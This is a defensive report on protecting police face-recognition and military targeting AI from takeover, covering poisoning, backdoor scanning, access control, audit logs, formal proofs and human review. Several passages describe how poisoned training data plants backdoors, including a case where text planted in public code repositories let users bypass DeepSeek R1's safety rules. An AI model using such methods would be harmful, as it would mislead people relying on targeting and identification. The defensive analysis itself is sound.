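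Some attacks need no trigger. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes one that adds pictures of an object from outside the model's known classes to the training data and labels them as one of those classes. A model trained this way could classify an enemy's new vehicle as friendly, and would make that error every time the vehicle appeared.

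All this evidence comes from laboratories. But *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, discusses the possibility that the United States might covertly poison an adversary's AI, and warns that others may do the same to American surveillance and targeting models. Zhong, Ling and Pun, who study backdoors in detectors for drone imagery, think their field has paid too little attention to security.

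### Should armies keep commercial models out?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, give an enemy more ways into military systems. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text and pictures from the web, where anyone can plant poisoned examples. They also employ many people to label data and rate the model's answers, any of whom could introduce a backdoor. Developers of safety-critical systems normally have to record where every part came from and who worked on it, which nobody can do for a commercial foundation model. Khlaaf and colleagues add that an attacker could bypass whatever an army later trains into the model, and conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models.

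Newer evidence supports the point about poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. They also describe a 2025 case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. According to *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), compromising one shared model or update channel may affect every system that depends on it.

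One argument against separating military models from commercial ones is that armies need outside data. Liezenga and colleagues report that armies are adopting public datasets and ready-made models because developing recognition software without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. A model trained on too few pictures makes more mistakes, which in targeting can kill people even without enemy interference. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still be inaccurate and could still leak their training data. Insiders could also still tamper with them. Banerjee and Aarne prefer to make commercial models safer through shared security standards, more research on detecting poisoning, and government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison the models.

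Much depends on the kind of model. An army that wants to recognise tanks from the air can take its own pictures, record the source of each and train a detector on them. This is expensive, but it provides the traceability that Khlaaf and colleagues want. A military-only language model would need so much text that its builders would probably turn to the same web pages, and they would collect the same poison. Separate ownership would then achieve little. For software that proposes targets, the sensible demand is a record of where the training data came from, and a model without one should not be used for that purpose, whoever owns it. (Whether a supplier could alter a model after delivery is a separate dispute.)

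### Defences during training

Developers can screen the training pictures. Le Roux and colleagues recommend running several independent face detectors over them and removing any whose labels don't fit what the detectors find. Liezenga and colleagues built a tool that looks for patches. It learns to reproduce ordinary photographs, then flags pictures with an area it reproduces badly. Given one poisoned and one clean vehicle picture, it rated the poisoned one more suspicious 94% of the time. The tool can't detect the attack by Yang and colleagues, where the pictures are genuine and only the labels are false.

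Another defence uses the speed at which a face model learns each identity. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that their models learned the poisoned identity faster than those of real people, presumably because a patch is easier to recognise than a face. So every 500 batches of pictures, they removed the identity that the model was learning fastest, stopping after ten removals. The backdoor disappeared from all five face models within 3,000 batches. Losing ten identities out of thousands does almost no harm to the model. But the method works only when the developer trains a model from scratch, and an attacker who knew about it could try to make the poisoned identity slower to learn.

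A police force that buys a finished model can't do any of this itself, but it can ask the supplier for the screening records, including how many pictures the supplier removed and why. If the supplier has never removed any, it probably hasn't checked them for tampering.

### Scanning a finished model

Buyers can check the model itself for backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) sums up years of work on this funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. One method searches the model's weights for statistical oddities. It is fast and does best on small models when the examiner has similar models for comparison. The other works backwards to find a trigger that would make the model misbehave. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

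Neither method is enough to certify that a model is clean. Reese and colleagues found that a technique developed for one kind of AI often fails on another. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) tested existing defences on object detectors, and none worked well against backdoors that affect everything in the scene at once. A search for triggers also can't find an edit that has no trigger, such as the one by Zehavi and colleagues. A positive result doesn't prove tampering, because models sometimes learn similar weaknesses by accident, such as associating cows with grass.

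If a scan finds a backdoor, the city should replace the model. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. One reason, according to *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), is that different triggers can lead to the same hidden behaviour, so training a model to ignore the known trigger may leave others working.

### Running two models

The city could run two face models from different suppliers on every picture. Le Roux and colleagues mention a defence of this type but consider it demanding, because it needs more computation and at least one untampered model.

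The rule for combining the results matters as much as the number of models. If the system raises an alert only when both models find a match, an attacker must alter both to create a false match but only one to hide someone. If either model can raise an alert, altering one is enough to create a false match, but hiding someone requires altering both. A street system should let either model raise an alert, because the operator can reject a false match but can't see a missing one. A system that had one false alert a week would then have about two. Requiring both models to match is safer at an unattended door, where nobody can reject a false match.

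Models from two suppliers may not be independent, because both suppliers may have started from the same public model or trained on the same collection of faces. A single poisoned source could then affect both models. The contract should require each supplier to name its starting model and its datasets.

### Signed files and retesting

A signature on the model file works like the signature on camera 417's video. The supplier signs the version it releases, and the server loads only that version. This protects against an intruder who edits the weights on the city's server, but not against a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier signed it.

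A signature that covers only the weights also misses tampering in the files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes hidden behaviour that an attacker can add to the wrappers and configuration files around language and vision models without changing the weights. In a face recognition system, the equivalent files set the match threshold and prepare the pictures. The signature should cover the whole package. The city should add its own signature after testing, so that the server won't load an update that only the supplier has approved.

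The most useful test after an update looks at each person's result instead of the average. The city takes a second photograph of everyone on the watchlist and checks that the new version of the system still matches it to the first. It then lists the people whom the old version recognised and the new one doesn't. Most will have one poor photograph, and the system will recognise them from a third or fourth. If a man has four good photographs and the new version can't match any of them, somebody should ask the supplier why.

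The test takes 10,000 comparisons, which is few for a system that makes 500 million a day. Finding the extra photographs takes most of the effort. The city should run the test on the live server and hide the photographs from the supplier, who could otherwise make sure that those particular pictures match. The first model the city installs has no older version to compare it with, so the city needs a second supplier's model.

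The test won't reveal a trigger, since nobody in the photographs is likely to be wearing one. To find out what a trigger could do, the assessor can, with the supplier's consent, have a specialist plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and give that copy to the people who approve updates. If they install it on a test server after looking at the accuracy score, they would probably install a model with a harmful backdoor too.

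## Limiting what one account, person or machine can do

If someone can use one login to install the recognition model, load the watchlist and maintain the cameras, whoever steals that login can get around most of the checks on each job.

The US Army had this problem with an early version of Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. It shows commanders data from sensors, drones and units in one shared view, and soldiers also use it to direct artillery. In July 2025 the Army awarded a contract for the prototype to Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, whose partners include Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir.

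### Every user could reach everything

Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, described the prototype's faults in an internal memo on 5 September 2025. Stone (2025) reported the memo for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the platform kept no log of what they did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed examining. Chiulli thought an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing, and wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk".

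Each fault made the others worse. An enemy who got in through a flawed application might have reached everything on the platform, and without a log, investigators could not have worked out what he had read or changed.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who could open what on the combined system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone that the teams had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that probably only one application still had vulnerabilities.

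*Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (Washington Technology, 2025) reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company's software, Lattice, already had the missing features and that the company had since turned them on. A product can therefore have access controls and logs that are turned off in the installed system. An assessor should log in as an ordinary user and try to open something that this user has no reason to see.

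Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said staff should have raised the problems in conversation. But someone who has to judge the system a year later needs a written record of what was wrong and who fixed it, even though talking may well be quicker.

### What the Army has said since

Most of the later evidence comes from the Army. In May 2026 a red team (testers playing the enemy) attacked NGC2 units with cyber and electronic weapons during a division-sized exercise. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), written for the Army, describes the attacks but does not report how many succeeded.

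In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation, said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Both measures address the memo's complaint about unchecked software.

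There is less evidence about access. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey said the Army still wanted to achieve attribute-based access control, in which staff label each piece of data and software compares the label with the user's role, unit and clearance before opening the data. None of these officials said how many users can still open data they don't need, which is the figure an assessor would most want.

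The Washington Times (2025) reported that a December 2025 version of the annual defence bill would hold back half of NGC2's development money until the Army sent lawmakers a report. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, mainly covers schedules and costs, but it notes that the Army, in its evaluation of a test in early 2026, left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events.

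In July the general whose division tested the platform called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). In October the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the platform, starting with a corps in the Pacific (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). The platform's early faults were real, and the Army seems to have fixed many of them, but there is little public evidence from outside the Army about how secure it is now.

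### Separate jobs, separate logins

The remedy for the memo's first fault is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Suppose 200 people have accounts on the invented city's system, and an intruder controls any given account with a probability of 1%. If every account can do everything, then:

chance that an intruder can edit the watchlist = 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

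If only six of the 200 can edit the list, the chance falls to about 6%. The city could divide the work like this:

| Role | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Camera technician | Repair and update cameras | Search recordings or open the watchlist |
| Control-room operator | Watch feeds, judge alerts, send patrols | Edit the list or change the threshold |
| List officer | Propose or approve entries | Watch feeds or install software |
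| Model engineer | Install tested models | Add faces or send patrols |
| Account administrator | Create and remove accounts | Use the powers those accounts have |
| Auditor | Read the logs | Change anything |

A military system also needs to divide control of the weapon. The officer who edits a target's coordinates should not be able to approve the strike, and the account that releases the weapon should accept only approved targets and be unable to change them.

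The account administrator is the weak point in this table, because an administrator can create a list officer's account and then log in with it. Granting a new power should therefore require two administrators, and the system should notify the auditor each time.

Old accounts are another weakness. Defense-Aerospace's *Extending ICAM into field units as the Army readies automated account provisioning* reports that slow removal of accounts and failure to separate duties recur every year in the Army's financial systems. The assessor can compare the list of accounts with the current staff list. Any account belonging to someone who has left should be closed that day.

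Programs need the same limits as people. The matching server has to read the watchlist but never has to write to it, and an AI agent that sorts alerts should have its own login with narrow permissions instead of using an operator's.

These limits slow work down, most of all when the only person with the right access is asleep. The city can let a supervisor grant a power for two hours, with an automatic notice to the auditor. People also get around security that makes their work too hard. Soldiers using an early version of NGC2's tablet software had to enter long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the companies to replace this with a single login, Axios reported. That was probably the right decision, but an intruder who steals a single login can get into more of the system.

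### What two approvers have in common

The city already requires one officer to propose a watchlist entry and another to approve it. If an intruder controls each of them with a probability of 1%, and the two risks are independent, then:

chance that both are compromised = 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

In practice the two officers may use the same computer, or the same help desk may reset both their passwords. An event that defeats several safeguards at once is a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of all compromises hit both officers. Each officer's 1% then splits into 0.1% from shared events and 0.9% from separate ones:

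chance that both are compromised ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 11 in 10,000

Shared events cause about ten of those 11. A third approver who uses the same computer and help desk would lower the figure only to about ten. Reducing shared events from a tenth of compromises to a twentieth would lower it to about six. The force should therefore buy separate devices before it pays for a third approver.

The figure of a tenth is an assumption, and a police force could hardly measure the true proportion. But it can list what its approvers have in common, such as a computer, a screen, a login service, an administrator or a software update. A shared screen is especially dangerous because malicious software could show both officers a missing child's record while they sign an entry for the journalist. Each officer should open the entry on a separate device that builds the signature from the same data it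 displays.

The calculation also covers only one particular pair of officers, while an intruder can use any pair that works. Six list officers form 15 pairs, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least two of the six are compromised is about 0.15%. If all 200 account holders could approve entries, it would be about 60%. So two-person approval achieves little when so many people can approve. Having the server pick the approver at random also helps, because an intruder with two accounts then can't choose one to approve the other's request.

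NGC2's shared data layer could be a common cause of failure on a much larger scale. Two divisions tested separate versions of NGC2, one led by Anduril and one by Lockheed Martin, until the Army put both on the same data layer in June 2026. Anduril leads that layer, with software from Palantir and Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). GAO reports that the Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

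A single data layer is easier to test and repair than two, and Anduril argues that it lets the Army replace other parts without rebuilding everything. The company also says that no single firm should control the whole system. But because every unit would depend on that layer, a flaw in it could affect all of them on the same day. An army that accepts this risk should know which functions would still work without the layer.

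### Logs an administrator can't rewrite

A log should record every search, view, change and approval, and every attempt the system refused. The person best placed to misuse the system is often an administrator who can also delete the record of that misuse.

To prevent this, the software can link the records with hashes, the short numbers that camera 417 uses to protect its video. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

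hash of record n = H( record n, hash of record n − 1 )

If an administrator alters record 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 501. The administrator could recalculate every later hash, so the server should send the newest hash and the number of records every hour to a body outside the force, such as the police inspectorate. The administrator can then rewrite only the records added since the last message without being detected. The outside body receives only a hash and a count, so it learns nothing about who is on the watchlist. It should telephone the force whenever a message fails to arrive.

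The chain can't show an action that the software never recorded. Each machine should therefore also send its records directly to a separate log server where the city's administrators have no accounts. To test this, the assessor can ask an administrator to search for a volunteer's name and then try every way to remove the record of that search.

Somebody also has to read the log. The Army has looked at using AI to find unusual patterns in account use. An official, Townes, warned in an interview with Federal News Network (2025) that logging in late at night doesn't make someone an insider threat. Simple rules will catch a good deal, such as an operator who searches for the same woman every day with no case number, or entries approved from an account while its owner is on holiday.

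### Updates from sixty companies

NGC2 combines more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, so new code arrives all the time. Each update needs signatures from both the supplier and the buyer, as does the model in the invented city.

Two further rules limit the damage. The server should refuse any version older than the one it is running. Otherwise an intruder could install an old version that has valid signatures and a publicly known flaw. The city should also install each camera update on 20 cameras first, then wait a day before installing it on the other 1,980. When the update repairs a serious flaw, the wait leaves those cameras exposed, so a named person should be able to shorten it and should record why.

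The Army's Project Gatekeeper was due to start on 23 October 2026. Companies submit software to an isolated environment where AI examines it, and the Army hopes to approve it in minutes instead of months. Chiulli, who wrote the 2025 memo, leads the project and is now acting chief information officer. Chiulli argues in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) that without a monitored way in, the Army can't be sure how code reaches its networks.

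A fast scan is better than none, but it looks for flaws, and a carefully written hidden function may have no flaws to find. A dishonest company could also keep changing its code and resubmitting it until it passes, so the Army should keep the rejected versions and look at what changed.

Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 require developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that matter for security or safety, and each project must record the models it used, according to MeriTalk. If an application passes within minutes, an assessor should ask which parts a person has read, and when.

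### Software with a mathematical proof

A scan can miss flaws, so a clean result doesn't show that software has none. Formal verification can go further and show that the code follows a specification, which is an exact statement of what the software must do. Engineers write the specification first, then construct a mathematical proof, and a computer checks every step.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this kind of limit on aircraft in the 2010s. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the project began with a hobbyist's quadcopter whose software was one large block, so anyone who broke into part of it controlled everything. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the program into separate partitions. After that, the red team, whose job was to break in, could no longer take over the quadcopter.

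The agency then moved to the Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter that can also carry pilots. The red team quickly reached the flight-control computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter. After the researchers rebuilt the software, the red team spent six weeks trying to get in and failed. The researchers then gave the red team access to the partition that ran the camera, but it could not get out of that partition, even in a later test with two pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

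Assessors should want this kind of evidence, because the testers started from inside the system. It also shows that isolation leaves some parts of the system exposed. Darren Cofer, one of the project's engineers, told Aviation Today that attackers could still interrupt the quadcopter's camera over Wi-Fi (*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). The Little Bird's camera can fix on a point on the ground, calculate its coordinates and guide the aircraft into an orbit above it. An intruder confined to such a camera might send false coordinates along the permitted route, and the flight software would follow them as its specification required.

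The Army has since tried related methods on a light vehicle. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) cites a DARPA estimate that broad use of such methods could remove 80 to 90% of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA developed many of these tools, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. Adoption is still slow. According to DARPA, the Air Force has chosen the MQ-9 Reaper drone for its own trial.

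AI has made such proofs more valuable because it finds flaws in ordinary code so quickly. Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026 because of this ability. The company expects that these tools may help attackers more at first and defenders more in the long run.

The seL4 kernel, the core program that keeps the other programs on a computer apart, is a good test case. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes it as the first kernel with a proof that its code matches its specification. Anthropic reported problems in it, and the seL4 developers issued a release to fix them. The problems were in configurations without a proof or in code that the proofs don't cover. This is good evidence for the proofs, but it also shows why buyers of "formally verified" software need to know which parts were verified.

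Proofs have been too expensive for most software. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tests language models on writing proofs for seL4. Using models this way could make proofs cheaper. A model's mistake does little harm, because the computer rejects a proof that doesn't work. People still have to make sure the specification correctly describes what the software should do.

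The city should look for a proof that a small part of the system is correct, such as the program that checks two signatures before it lets an entry onto the watchlist. Nobody can prove that a much larger face model recognises the right man, because there is no exact specification of what he looks like.

### Who can stop the system

If false alerts are sending armed officers after innocent people, the duty supervisor should be able to stop the alerts without a second person's approval. Restarting them should take two people, because by then there is time to check whether the cause is gone.

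An intruder may also want to halt the system. A gang that can halt the city's matching for 20 minutes can drive a wanted man past all 2,000 cameras without changing the list. If ten supervisors can each halt the system from anywhere, and an intruder has a 1% chance of controlling each account, he has about a 10% chance of being able to halt it.

Armies face the same difficulty with larger stakes. Townes told Federal News Network that the Army has "a kill switch" because it manages all its users' accounts together. That is very useful for shutting out a stolen account everywhere at once. An enemy who captured the switch could shut out the soldiers instead. (A supplier that hosts the software may hold a similar switch.)

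The city can keep the benefit and reduce the risk. A physical switch in the control room should work without a network. A remote halt should cover only one district, trigger a phone call to the supervisor on duty, and end after 30 minutes unless someone in the control room confirms it. Automatic isolation, which NGC2 used on the suspicious application, also needs a limit, because an intruder could make a healthy program look infected to get it shut down.

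The force also has to decide in advance what will keep running when the system is stopped. In the city, the cameras should keep recording while matching and automatic messages to patrols stop. Officers then work from printed photographs and descriptions over the radio. The screens should show in large letters that matching is off, because an empty list of alerts otherwise looks the same as a night with no matches. The signature checks on the video and the list used for matching must stay on throughout.

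When a targeting system stops, it should leave no strike approved, but troops still need to know where their own side is. Defences against incoming missiles are a harder case because doing nothing can also kill people, so their crews need a way to operate them manually.

An army will need its fallback even if no enemy ever breaks in. At the July 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert, some soldiers lost parts of NGC2 when their connections failed, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the tablets. It was so hot that soldiers cooled the equipment with T-shirts soaked in ice water, Lawrence reported. Once everyone trusts the tablets, units may stop practising with the whiteboards. The city could test its operators by switching off matching for one shift every few months without warning them.

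### Going back to a good list and a good model

After a takeover, the force first has to find out when the intruder got in, which it can do only if the log is intact. If he got in 40 days ago and the city keeps 30 days of backups, every copy may contain his changes. The city should therefore also keep one copy a month for at least a year, on storage that the live system's administrators can't erase.

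Staff should replace account logins and keys next, before they restore the watchlist. Otherwise, an intruder with a stolen login can change the list again. They should reinstall the servers from signed copies instead of cleaning them, because a single overlooked program can let the intruder back in.

Restoring the watchlist takes longest. The city loads the last signed list from before the break-in, then checks everything that has changed since. If that list is 40 days old and staff change 100 entries a day, there are 4,000 changes to check, which takes one person about 133 hours at two minutes each. Staff check removals first, because the old list still contains people the police have since cleared, and patrols would stop them again. If the intruder never reached the police records, the city can rebuild the list from those records and skip most of this work.

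To restore the model, the engineers reload the last version that the city tested and signed before the break-in, and check its hash against the copy stored outside the network. They then recompute the embeddings of all 10,000 faces, because embeddings from different versions of a model may not be comparable. Finally, they repeat the test that checks each listed person against a second photograph. If the force suspects that the supplier delivered the model with a backdoor, it needs a model from another supplier.

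The server should reject video from each camera until technicians have checked or reinstalled it. The force should also review every stop that followed an alert in those 40 days, because some of the people stopped may face criminal cases that began with a forged entry.

A force can rehearse all of this on spare machines. The assessor adds a false face to the list in a copy of the system, lets several weeks of ordinary changes accumulate, and then asks the staff to recover the system without telling them which entry is false. The assessor records how long they take, how many genuine entries they lose, and whether the false face is still on the list when they declare the system clean.

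## Making human confirmation independent of the system

Until staff find a false watchlist entry or a forged video feed, the person reviewing an alert may be the last safeguard before an arrest or a strike. When somebody raises the risk of a takeover, suppliers and officials often reply that a human still makes the decision, even if an intruder gets in.

That reply holds only if the reviewer has evidence the intruder doesn't control, enough time to examine it and the authority to refuse. A control-room operator with two pictures on a screen and a minute to compare them may have none of these. (An intruder who can mark alerts as confirmed doesn't need to fool anybody.)

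### What a second piece of evidence is worth

At the pessimistic error rate, the invented city gets about 500 false alerts a day. Suppose that five people on the watchlist walk past a camera each day and the system recognises nine in ten. That adds 4.5 true alerts, for a total of about 502:

chance that an alert is right = 4.5 / 502 ≈ 0.9%

More evidence raises this chance if it is likelier to turn up when the match is right than when it is wrong. Statisticians multiply the odds by the ratio of the two:

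new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the match is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Say the police file describes a tattoo on the wanted man's left hand. An officer in the street would notice it 90% of the time on the right man and would see something similar on 0.9% of strangers, so the sighting is 100 times likelier with the right man. The odds that the officer has the right man start at 4.5 to 497.5, and the tattoo raises them to 450 to 497.5, a chance of about 48%. That is still slightly worse than even, so the officer should keep asking questions. If the man then produces a bank card in the name on the file, and that is also 100 times likelier for the right man, the chance rises to about 99%.

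An operator might instead look at the camera's picture again. This can help if the software has confused two similar faces, because a trained person may spot the difference. But if an intruder has put the wanted man's face into the video, the operator will see that face whether or not the man is in the street. The ratio is then one, and the chance stays at 0.9%, no matter how many operators check the same feed.

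Many sources are only partly independent. Suppose that in 5% of false alerts, whoever caused the alert also controls the second item of evidence and makes it agree. In the other 95%, the item wrongly confirms the match 1% of the time:

chance that the item confirms a false match = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

Even if the item always confirms a true match, the ratio is about 17 instead of 100, and the chance rises only to about 13%. A more accurate check would hardly help, because the shared 5% keeps the ratio below 20. This is a common-cause failure, so the city should separate its sources before adding more.

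In a good system that sends one false alert a week, about 97% of alerts would be right before anyone checked them. But that figure describes ordinary weeks, and an intruder chooses when to send a false alert. An operator who has just seen 30 correct alerts in a row has little reason to doubt the next one.

### Which evidence an intruder can reach

What counts as independent depends on which part of the system the intruder controls.

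| Takeover | Evidence the intruder also controls | Evidence probably out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| False images in the video | The live feed and its recording | An officer's own view of the person |
| False watchlist entry | The stored photograph and the reason for listing | The court's record of the warrant |
| Altered model | The similarity score | A fingerprint |
| False coordinates for a target | Any map drawn from those coordinates | Another aircraft with its own navigation |
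| Altered software on the reviewer's screen | Everything on the screen | A call to a number from a separate list |

The tattoo and the bank card show only who the man is, and proof of identity can't clear someone whose entry is false, such as the journalist. If nobody has checked an entry at its source, the reviewer needs one outside source for the person's identity and another for the reason for the entry.

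Military planners can use the same approach. The informant who reportedly confirmed Khamenei's meeting was independent evidence, because nobody could have faked the informant's report by tampering with Tehran's traffic cameras. Public maps can also help. The Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Experts mentioned in a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV hope that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Someone who had altered the army's target data would then have to alter the public map too. Public maps go out of date, so a match is weak evidence that a target is valid, but a mismatch should stop the process until somebody explains it.

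### How often people follow bad advice

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured it among 236 West Point cadets in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

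In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The totals of 516 and 1,592 include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

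The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers doing a short survey for bonus points, with no lives at stake. The public had also answered three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI tools.

If the city's operators did as well as the cadets, they would still approve about 41 of 500 false alerts a day. If the operators' mistakes were independent, an intruder who sent ten forged alerts would have a 58% chance of getting at least one approved.

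Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6%). Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible as long as the description is true. After a takeover, the description may be out of date, because the system passed its tests before somebody altered it.

Kahn and colleagues found that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concluded that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure probably overstates distrust. Four of the nine versions of the task involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the results. The figure therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing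 to change.

Other research suggests that motivation matters a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing their own kind of work showed much weaker bias or none. By that standard, a detective with one case is well placed to resist the bias, but an operator clearing hundreds of alerts in a night is more like the online workers, who earn more by finishing faster.

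Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A police force whose system is nearly always right should therefore expect its reviewers to become less careful.

The aircraft experiment involved neither faces nor a deliberate deceiver, so a force needs to measure its own staff.

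### Time to check and authority to refuse

With 502 alerts a day, a single operator working around the clock has less than three minutes for each one. If checking an outside source takes ten minutes, the city needs 84 hours of work a day, or about ten and a half people on eight-hour shifts. In the good system, with four or five alerts a day, the same checks take less than an hour. A low false alert rate gives staff enough time to look for an intruder, although it doesn't stop one.

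Armies can run short of time to confirm targets even when their software is accurate. According to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target. That may be enough to confirm a radar station that analysts have watched for years, but it is very little for a house added to the list that morning.

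Authority is harder to measure, but the paperwork gives some indication. If operators have to justify every refusal but no approvals, they will learn to approve. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes such an arrangement for getting counter-drone equipment to troops. Under a September 2026 memo, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. This may be a reasonable way to speed up a slow bureaucracy, but it would be a bad way to review alerts or targets. The memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged.

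The city should ask operators for a short reason whether they confirm or refuse an alert. A junior operator must be able to refuse an alert that a senior officer wants to pursue, and the system should take no action when nobody answers.

### Rules for police and border agencies

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is stricter than British police guidance, which lets one trained person confirm an alert. The article requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify an identification by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are the main public uses of such systems.

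The two people don't have to use different sources, and one of them can be the system's operator. They could both examine the same forged picture and agree that it shows the wanted man. A police force could satisfy the article without raising the chance that the alert is right above 0.9%, so an assessor should ask what each person looked at.

Article 15 of the Act requires suppliers to make high-risk AI systems resistant to outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance, including by poisoning training data or designing inputs to fool the model. This helps protect the evidence on the reviewer's screen, but the reviewer still needs a source outside the system in case the protection fails.

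Neither article applies to these systems yet. An amendment postponed the duties for remote biometric identification from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) lists this as one of two new dates for high-risk systems. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover dedicated targeting software.

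The US Department of Homeland Security prohibits arrests, searches and seizures based solely on AI output. But according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revision in autumn 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive its prohibitions, as long as the exception is lawful and the reasons are recorded. An assessor should ask to see any waivers, because the rule against relying on AI alone doesn't protect people whose cases are covered by a waiver.

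### What the Pentagon requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but this wording does not require a person to approve every target.

The directive also addresses takeover by requiring weapons to have cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. Weapons must work against an enemy who adapts, and any AI in them must withstand spoofing. Staff must be able to audit the data sources. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, and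 a substantial change to the algorithms can require a new review.

These rules don't apply to unarmed aircraft or to systems that aren't weapons. They may therefore not cover a surveillance drone or the software that turns its video into a list of proposed targets, although an intruder in either could send a missile to the wrong house without touching the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a smaller update to the existing definitions. Whichever approach the Pentagon takes, the duties on tampering and testing should cover the software that proposes targets.

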